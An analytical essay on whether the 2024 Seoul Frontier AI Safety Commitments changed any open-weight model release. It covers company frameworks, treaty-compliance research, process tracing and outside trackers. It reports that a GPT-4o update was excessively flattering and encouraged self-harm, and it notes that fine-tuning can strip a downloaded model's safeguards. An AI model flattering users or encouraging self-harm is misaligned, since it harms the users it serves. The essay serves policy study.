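# Did Signing the Seoul AI Safety Commitments Change Any Open-Weight Release?

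## What the Seoul commitments require and how they reach open weights

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks within the framework's limits.

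Some signatories, including Meta and OpenAI, have published models for anyone to download. For them, the Seoul commitments might mean withholding, delaying or altering a release they would otherwise have made. But a company can also hold a model back under thresholds in safety rules that it wrote before Seoul and would have followed anyway. Such a decision would not show that signing made any difference.

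### Weights, and why a release is final

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to open-weight releases, where the weights are available to download. Chatbots and programming interfaces fall in between, because people can use the model but it stays on the company's computers. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers keep back the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach a restrictive licence.

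While a company keeps a model's weights to itself, every request passes through its systems, so it can filter requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model is open-weight and people were downloading it more than three million times a month when the paper was written. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it and pass it on.

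Users who download a model's weights can disable its safeguards. If a filter sits outside the model, they can simply not run it. Refusals trained into the weights last somewhat longer, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Results so far are mixed. Some experiments sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, while one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect.

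A safety limit can therefore affect an open-weight model only before the company uploads the weights.

### What the companies promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, five of which are relevant to releasing weights. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks across its life, "including before deploying". The assessment should consider the setting in which people will use the model, how well the safeguards work, and foreseeable misuse. Fine-tuning a downloadable model to remove its refusals is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse. Read carefully, the paragraph therefore implies that companies should test a version from which they have tried to remove the refusals themselves, although it doesn't mention such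 a test.

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and checks whether its models have reached them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and take advice from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". A note at the end of the text lets companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. Under the same note, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

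Paragraph III covers mitigations to keep risk under the threshold, such as changes to the system's behaviour and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

Paragraph IV contains the central promise, that companies will continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

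Pre-mitigation risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after they are applied. When a company offers a model through a programming interface, its filters and monitoring can make residual risk much lower than pre-mitigation risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, notes in its later edition that such protections work only while the developer keeps the weights in its possession. Once a company publishes them, residual risk rises towards pre-mitigation risk, less whatever reduction the company achieved by filtering the training data or making the model harder to corrupt. A model could therefore stay within its risk threshold as a hosted service and exceed the same threshold as a download. This is how the Seoul commitments reach open weights,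 though it is an inference from paragraph IV and the text does not state it.

In paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their governments. A company that held back a model because of a threshold might therefore tell its government but not the public.

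### What the text leaves open

The commitments never use the terms "open-weight" or "open source". They also don't define "deploy", though publishing weights surely counts as deploying on any ordinary reading. They mention weights twice, in the preamble and in paragraph III, both times in the context of protecting *unreleased* weights from theft. The word "unreleased" suggests that the drafters knew some companies release their weights and chose not to address the practice.

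The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release that announced the commitments, quotes representatives of two signatories who supported open release. Nick Clegg of Meta praised the open release of Llama 3 and the case for "democratizing access". Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". Neither seems to have thought that signing called those plans into question.

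Each company also writes its own thresholds, which are hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, NVIDIA scores models from one to five and sends those with the top score to an independent committee, while Meta will not release a model that reaches the "high" level in its framework. One of xAI's criteria is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, which may be a sensible test for a chatbot, but anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

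Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, lets the company accept the security arrangements for a model that has reached a critical capability level if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", so a dangerous capability does not by itself rule out publishing the weights. Such wording is common enough that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found it difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. There was also no shared rule for release decisions, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, was still calling for them to rest on concrete, testable safety criteria.

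The commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This leaves a large gap for open-weight models, which have usually trailed the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year in early 2026, and narrowing. Taken literally, the definition excludes any open model that is even a few months behind, so a signatory could publish one without any assessment and still keep its commitments. The definition is also relative, so a model that can help a novice make a pathogen could fall out of scope when a competitor releases a stronger one, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A company's own framework may cover more than the Seoul text does, but the commitments don't require it to.

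The commitments also set no penalty for breaking them and give no outside body the job of checking compliance. When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. But Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction.

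Law has since filled part of the gap. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company that sticks to its thresholds in 2026 may be doing so because of the California law rather than the Seoul commitments.

### Who signed, and whose framework came first

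Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's publication page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the newcomers that day as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10 and 11 February 2025. The four newcomers therefore signed three days before the deadline.

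Three signatories already had safety frameworks when the commitments were announced, so they did not need the deadline. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to May 2024. In the government's press release, OpenAI referred to the framework it had "adopted last year". Zhu dates Google DeepMind's framework to 17 May, four days before the announcement, so the approaching summit may have influenced its timing.

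These dates matter because only a framework that a company first published after signing the Seoul commitments, and in response to them, can contain a threshold derived from them.

| Signatory | First framework | Room for a Seoul-derived threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | No |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | No |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Yes |
| Magic | July 2024, seven months before it signed | No |
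| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | 10 February 2025, as a draft | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | After Seoul | Yes |
| NVIDIA | By December 2025 | Only if it came after 7 February 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | No |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | None as of December 2025 | No |

Magic published its policy after the Seoul summit but before signing the commitments, so the policy may have been a response to the summit but hardly to a promise Magic had not yet made. The three early companies have all revised their frameworks since. METR lists a second version of Anthropic's policy in October 2024 and several more up to 2026. Any threshold that first appears in one of those versions came after Seoul, but Anthropic already had a framework by then, so the date alone is not enough to tell whether the threshold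 resulted from signing or from ordinary revision.

The last two rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what signatories have published. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That makes eight of twenty signatories without a framework for severe risks, the same count as in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The number with a framework was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu assembled every public version. The eight without one include the Technology Innovation Institute, which has stated a commitment to open release, and 01.ai, which MLex says specialises in open-source models.

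### From a signature to a release decision

For signing to change what happens to a model's weights, four things must follow. Because it signed, the company publishes a framework it would not otherwise have published, or a stricter one than it would have. The framework sets a threshold at which open-weight release is forbidden or subject to conditions. The company then tests a model and finds that the model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule this out. Because of that result, the company withholds the weights, postpones their release or publishes something different.

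There is fairly good evidence that signing led some companies to publish frameworks. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit and xAI on the summit's first day, as one would expect from companies working to the Seoul deadline. Signing did not lead to Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, but those frameworks can still affect releases. OpenAI could test an open-weight model, find it too dangerous under the Preparedness Framework and withhold it, and the Seoul commitments might have played no part.

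The Seoul commitments have little way to constrain releases by the eight companies that have published no framework, because these companies have no published threshold that a model could cross in testing. At other companies, a release can still go ahead if the framework's wording allows it after a threshold is crossed, or if the model is too far behind the frontier for the company to apply the framework.

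Signing the commitments would probably leave most open-weight releases unchanged, because most models would test below the risk thresholds. A signatory that assesses a model, finds it below every threshold and publishes the weights has fully kept its promise, but the promise has not changed the release, except perhaps its date if the company would otherwise have skipped the tests.

Even when a model crosses the threshold, people still decide whether to release it, and they weigh other factors. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, gives the chief executive or a delegate the final say, including the power to accept residual risks. A company may also keep weights private to protect a commercial lead, which outsiders can't distinguish from caution.

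## How to tell whether signing changed a decision

Signing the Seoul commitments changed a release decision if the company would have treated the model's weights differently had it not signed. That difference, called the counterfactual effect of signing, might be a month's delay, an extra round of safety training before release, or a decision never to release the weights. Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done without signing, so outsiders have to infer it.

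If a company withholds a model because of a threshold, signing changed the decision only if the company would otherwise have lacked the threshold or overridden it. The second possibility matters for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose frameworks came before Seoul. A company might be more reluctant to override its existing thresholds after promising two governments to respect them. This effect would not show in the framework's text, so it is harder to find than a new threshold.

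### Why outsiders rarely see the effect

Companies seldom announce the models they decide not to release. A model that does badly in safety tests may never get a public name, and its developers may train it further and release the result months later. Outsiders mostly learn of a changed decision when the company had already promised the weights, as OpenAI had before it delayed gpt-oss in 2025, so they can't tell whether there are many unannounced cases or none.

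Companies also deliberate in private, through meetings and messages that employees usually can't publish, and paragraph VII of the commitments lets companies withhold sensitive details from the public.

A company's public explanation of a release decision can exaggerate or understate the role of safety. A company that delays a release looks better if it cites caution than if it admits that the engineering is unfinished or that it wants to charge for access, and citing caution also suggests that the model is very capable. But a company that plans to sell hosted access to the same model may play down its safety concerns to avoid calling the model dangerous.

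Most decisions also have several causes. Suppose a company's safety team wants to keep a model's weights private because of a threshold, and its sales team wants to because customers will pay for access. If either reason alone would have been enough, the threshold did not change the decision, even though the safety team was sincere and the threshold appears in the meeting minutes.

### Easy promises and willing signatories

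Checking whether the signatories have kept their promises doesn't show whether signing changed their decisions, because they may have promised only what they already planned to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised a similar problem with research on treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Some scholars of international law had found that states mostly comply although hardly anyone punishes them for cheating, and concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper objects that states choose their treaties and rarely spend much effort negotiating ones they expect to break. It imagines a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals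 are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, larger agreed cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the model is right, treaties with weak enforcement should tend to be shallow, and many were. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. Most cuts in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, came before countries ratified the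 Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues concede that their estimates of depth are crude and that a few arms treaties look deep despite having no enforcement provisions.

The Seoul signatories choose how demanding their commitments are, first when they decide to sign and again when they write their own thresholds. A company could set a threshold well above anything its next open-weight model will reach, publish the weights and still comply fully. The commitments are also easier to keep for a company that never publishes weights, because it can rely on filters and monitoring where an open-weight developer might have to give up the release.

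A promise can also look effective because the parties who sign it already meant to behave well. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) studied this selection effect in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in the last few years before they signed. The Fund generally urged members to sign only after they had removed most restrictions.

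Statistical controls for a country's trade, reserves and growth don't solve the problem, because some of the reasons for signing are impossible to measure. In a simplified form of von Stein's model, a state's inclination to sign is

z* = θ + wγ + μ

where θ is a baseline, w stands for the measured influences, γ for their weights and μ for everything unmeasured, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy. Its inclination to restrict payments is

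y* = α + xβ + ε

where α is a baseline that may differ between signatories and non-signatories, and ε again holds the unmeasured influences. The treaty's effect is the difference between the two values of α. If μ and ε are negatively correlated, the governments keenest to sign are also the least inclined to restrict, for reasons missing from the data, and an ordinary regression gives the treaty credit for those reasons.

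Von Stein estimated the correlation for signatories at −0.53. An earlier analysis of the same data controlled only for measured influences and found signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. When von Stein also accounted for unmeasured influences, signatories were 13% less likely to do so in the first year after lifting restrictions, and the treaty had almost no effect by the second year. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect in the earlier analysis, depending on the year.

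Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that von Stein's estimator relies on strong assumptions about how unmeasured influences are distributed, and that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. The second point applies to the Seoul commitments regardless of who is right about the statistics. Anthropic's 2023 framework is good evidence that Anthropic was inclined to make such promises anyway, but signing could still have made it stick to them more closely.

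Signatories to the Seoul commitments were also screened much less than the Fund's were. Companies could sign first and write a framework later, and some still have none. Because signing required so little, it could attract companies with something to hide as well as careful ones.

The chemical industry seems to have had this trouble with Responsible Care, a programme its American trade association created in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade of falling public trust. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, set their own targets and assessed their own progress. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions they had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its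 size and line of business. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. Members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each firm or plant with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't speed up members' improvement.

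Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. To correct for selection, they used factors that influenced whether a firm joined but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. They found that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains why nobody can know the direction of the bias in advance. A simple comparison makes the programme look better than it is if the firms that join would have cleaned up anyway, and worse than it is if they join because they find it hard to clean up and want help.

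Both patterns are plausible among the Seoul signatories, so a simple comparison with other companies could overstate or understate the effect of signing. It could also miss an effect that spread to companies that didn't sign. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 while members kept improving at the same rate as before, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it.

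Another difficulty is that no public inventory exists of the models that companies trained and tested but did not release. In the chemical studies, King and Lenox could measure performance because American law made plants report their emissions, and they remark that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Other reasons to keep weights private

Even if a company signed the Seoul commitments, set a threshold and then withheld a model, it may have withheld the model for another reason. Some of these reasons predate the commitments, and others arose later.

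| Possible cause | In play since | How it could lead a company to withhold, delay or alter a release |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial strategy | Before Seoul | The company expects to earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away |
| Competition | Before Seoul | Rivals could build on the weights, or a rival's new model makes this one look weak |
| Reputation | Before Seoul | The company fears blame for a download it can't recall |
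| Frameworks older than Seoul | September 2023 (Anthropic), December 2023 (OpenAI), May 2024 (Google) | The model reaches a threshold that the company already had |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | The company has promised European regulators to define risk levels and keep within them |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | State law requires the company to comply with its own published framework |
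| US government pressure | 2026 | Officials ask for a delay, or the company expects them to object |

Dates can rule out some causes. Pressure that began in 2026 can't explain a delay in 2025, but a law that took effect in 2026 could, because companies prepare for laws in advance, much as future signatories of Article VIII lifted restrictions before they signed. In December 2025, a month before Senate Bill 53 came into force, METR was already comparing companies' frameworks with the bill's wording.

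The European code and California's Senate Bill 53 both overlap with the Seoul commitments. Under the code, as METR quotes it, signatories are to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Both leave the choice of thresholds largely to the company, as the Seoul text does.

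Without the Seoul commitments, a developer that made its decision before either set of rules was expected might have had no threshold at all. A large developer deciding in 2026 would still have had the threshold it wrote for California, which might have been laxer or about the same. The difference attributable to signing therefore shrinks over time.

The commitments may have influenced the people who drafted these rules. That would be an effect of the Seoul summit, but it would have affected a company whether or not the company had signed.

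### Tracing a single decision

Twenty signatories and a handful of visible decisions are too few for the statistical corrections that researchers used on treaties and chemical plants. Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case. The investigator works out what evidence each explanation should have left and looks for evidence that can distinguish between them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test.

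A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failing one eliminates an explanation, while passing only means it could still be true. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but a true explanation can fail one. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence seldom does that, but several together sometimes can. Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the dog's silence in the night is only a straw in the wind. It suggests that the dog knew the visitor, but doesn't prove who the visitor was.

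The claim that signing changed a release must first pass some hoop tests, which are conditions that must hold if the claim is true. The company must have signed before it made the decision. If the claim is that signing created the threshold, no earlier framework can contain that threshold. The company must also have had the test result, or a specific worry about what the test would show, before it changed its plans.

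For claims that get this far, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. A dated internal record, written when the company made the decision, that gives the threshold as the reason. This is close to a smoking gun for the threshold. For signing, the record must also mention the Seoul commitments, or the threshold must be one that the company adopted because of them.
2. A reversed release plan. If a company had scheduled the download and cancelled it after a test, the schedule shows what it would otherwise have done, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. The reversal alone doesn't reveal the reason, because a competitor's launch in the same week could have had the same result.
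3. A public statement from the time of the decision. The company has to choose its reason before it knows how events will turn out, and readers can compare that reason with the framework then in force. It still has the incentives to shade the truth described above.
4. A later explanation, such as an interview a year afterwards. By then executives know how the decision turned out and may face lawsuits or new laws that make one account more convenient than another.
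5. Coincidence in time. A company signed in May 2024 and held back a model some time later. Every decision since then fits this description, including the ones that signing had nothing to do with.

These kinds of evidence are stronger in combination. A cancelled schedule shows what the company would otherwise have done and an internal record shows why it changed course, so together they could come close to being doubly decisive. Collier also recommends looking for side effects of the supposed cause. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes takes some lame sheep as a sign that the horse's trainer had practised on them the operation he planned for the horse. A company that took its signature seriously might have hired outside testers, shared results with its government or applied the same threshold to other models. Such traces are weak evidence about any one release, but outsiders can sometimes find them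 even when the company's deliberations stay secret.

Investigators can also rule out rival causes until only one is left. This is risky here because an outsider would not know to list a secret commercial reason.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in this part are invented and describe no real company. They show how far different kinds of evidence should move an open-minded reader. Bayes' rule gives the probability that signing mattered (S) after seeing some evidence (E):

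P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that signing mattered to a company's release decision, and the company then delays releasing the weights. Companies delay releases for many reasons, so say that a delay was 50% likely if signing mattered and 40% likely if it didn't. The new probability is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.32), or about 24%, which is only slightly higher than before.

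Suppose that, instead of the delay, the reader learns of a dated internal record that cites a Seoul-derived threshold as the reason for the decision. Such a record might be 30% likely to exist and come to light if signing mattered, and 1% likely if it didn't. Starting again from 20%, the probability that signing mattered becomes 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.008), or about 88%. The record is strong evidence, even though it is far from certain to appear if signing mattered, because it would so rarely appear otherwise.

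For the same reason, the lack of a record is weak evidence against an effect. With these figures, a reader who looks for a record and finds none should lower their estimated probability of an effect from 20% to about 15%.

The result depends heavily on the 1%. If companies often cite thresholds in internal documents to make commercial decisions look like safety decisions, the figure might be 10%, and the same record would raise the probability to only 43%. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, caution that probabilities in this kind of work "cannot be unambiguously specified", but they still find the arithmetic useful because it can show exactly where two people disagree. Here the disagreement would be over how often a company writes down a safety reason that it doesn't mean.

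The second example is about what to conclude when the public record shows no changed decisions. Suppose that signing changed three decisions across all the signatories, and that each had an independent 20% chance of becoming public. The probability that all three stayed hidden is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who at first thought three changed decisions and none were equally likely should still give three about a 34% chance after finding no public evidence of any.

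Silence would be stronger evidence that signing changed no decisions if companies were more open. If each decision had a 60% chance of being disclosed, the probability of seeing none of the three would fall to about 6%. The evidence would be weaker if one secretive company had made all three decisions, because whatever kept the first hidden would probably keep the others hidden too.

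## What outside trackers record about the signatories

Several outside groups track how well the signatories have kept their Seoul promises. They record which companies have published a safety framework, and most also grade what the frameworks contain. None measures whether a company withheld, delayed or altered a release of weights because of a threshold, and none has reported such a case. Their records show which signatories had a rule that could have stopped a release, which narrows the search for such cases.

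### Who has published a framework

METR keeps the simplest record, an index with links to the frameworks. In December 2025 it counted twelve companies, leaving out IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover other matters. This was a judgement call, since an earlier edition of METR's comparison of frameworks (METR, 2025) described both documents as similar to the rest and as responses to the Seoul commitments. If they were responses, signing led both companies to write something, even if neither wrote a framework for severe risks.

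METR warns that listing a document in its index does not mean endorsing it. It keeps the index up to date, and by November 2026 it listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the fifth version since February.

The comparison report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the frameworks' contents in more detail. For its December 2025 edition, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, two of which bear on release decisions. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds. Nine also set conditions for halting deployment, which METR defines as a commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has suitable safeguards. Naver sets conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, while Magic sets thresholds but promises only to halt development. Cohere and NVIDIA have neither element.

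A condition for halting deployment is the closest item in any of the trackers to a rule on releasing weights. METR quotes the frameworks at length so that readers can judge the wording, but it counts vague and precise conditions the same way.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories as the deadline of 10 February 2025 passed. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Ten had publicly failed to fulfil some part of the commitments, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had published frameworks by then, and METR counts them as publishers. The two trackers agree on the facts but apply different tests, since METR records whether a document exists, while The Midas Project judged whether it did everything the company had promised. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including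 OpenAI and Microsoft.

Those grades come from the month of the deadline. Companies that had just written their first framework had hardly had time to apply it to a release, so the grades could not have shown an effect on open-weight releases even if The Midas Project had looked for one.

### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, has rated the companies since October 2024. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported its first results, which included poor ratings for OpenAI, Meta and xAI. By the next round, in July 2025, Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high as Meta. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans".

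Meta published its first framework between those two rounds, so its rise fits the idea that the Seoul deadline made companies write down their plans. But some of the rise may come from a change in method. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI explain that the first round covered all of a company's public documents and the later ones only its framework.

Their December 2025 paper scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, for a framework that SaferAI helped write. Meta had 21%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice of its peers on every criterion would reach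 54%.

The totals are low partly because the scoring criteria were deliberately demanding. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which matters more for weight releases than the totals do. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached, so a company that wants to publish a model can usually argue that the model does not cross them.

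The most recent of these assessments, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, the current name of the signatory Zhipu.ai, got a D-, and xAI and Mistral each got an F. The two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, got a D- and an F, similar to the signatories without a framework.

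One Future of Life Institute indicator directly concerns the Seoul commitments and lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. The institute's experts also relied partly on evidence from SaferAI and used SaferAI's indicators to assess the frameworks, so poor marks from both groups are not independent findings.

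The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The central Seoul promise has no such exception. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, turned some of its binding promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to follow alone. A count of published frameworks does not capture these changes, since it was twelve both before and after them.

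### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the closest systematic study of a comparable promise. It scores all sixteen companies that made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House from July 2023 onward. Ten of them also signed the Seoul commitments.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They gathered what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, both by reading and by automated search, and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met. A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence. The company may have kept its promise privately, and it had never agreed to publish proof for most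 of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Scores were especially low for the security of model weights, which had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Companies averaged 17% on these, or about eight of the 48 points available across all sixteen companies. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. All five signed in Seoul, but so did Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and NVIDIA, which scored zero.

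This finding concerns theft, which the Seoul text also asks companies to guard against, and is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a planned open-weight release. Silence is also easier to excuse on this commitment than on the others because, as Wang and colleagues note, describing defences in detail may help an attacker. Meta's zero is even harder to interpret because Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect from theft.

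The scores also cannot show that the promise changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places with at least 60% each, and companies that signed early tended to outscore those that signed later. This pattern is consistent with a selection effect, in which the most willing companies signed first. The automated searches went back to the start of 2023, some months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing.

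Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, partly to make clear whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Such a report from each Seoul signatory would have been better evidence than any of the grades.

### What the trackers leave out

To record an effect on weights, a tracker would have to find out what the company had planned to publish for each model, what its tests found, and what it then published and when. Grading a framework requires none of this. Stelling and colleagues excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe a particular model and its safety tests, because they vary too much in depth to compare fairly. That is reasonable for grading promises, but a model card is one of the first places an outsider might learn that a threshold had altered a release.

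The Future of Life Institute uses model cards, but none of its 37 indicators covers decisions about publishing weights. The closest one concerns whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) separates developers by release strategy and finds that the five open-weight developers disclosed more on average than the eight closed ones, although Meta was in the bottom half. But the index measures disclosure, so a company could score well without ever having reconsidered a release.

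The literature around the trackers contains an example of a threshold limiting access to a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Anthropic's decision not to offer its Mythos model to the public because of the model's cyberattack abilities. However, Anthropic was restricting who could use a model on its own systems, and it would not have published the weights in any case. Its framework also predated Seoul. Zhang still considers the effectiveness of such frameworks largely untested and doubts that anyone knows whether they would hold under pressure.

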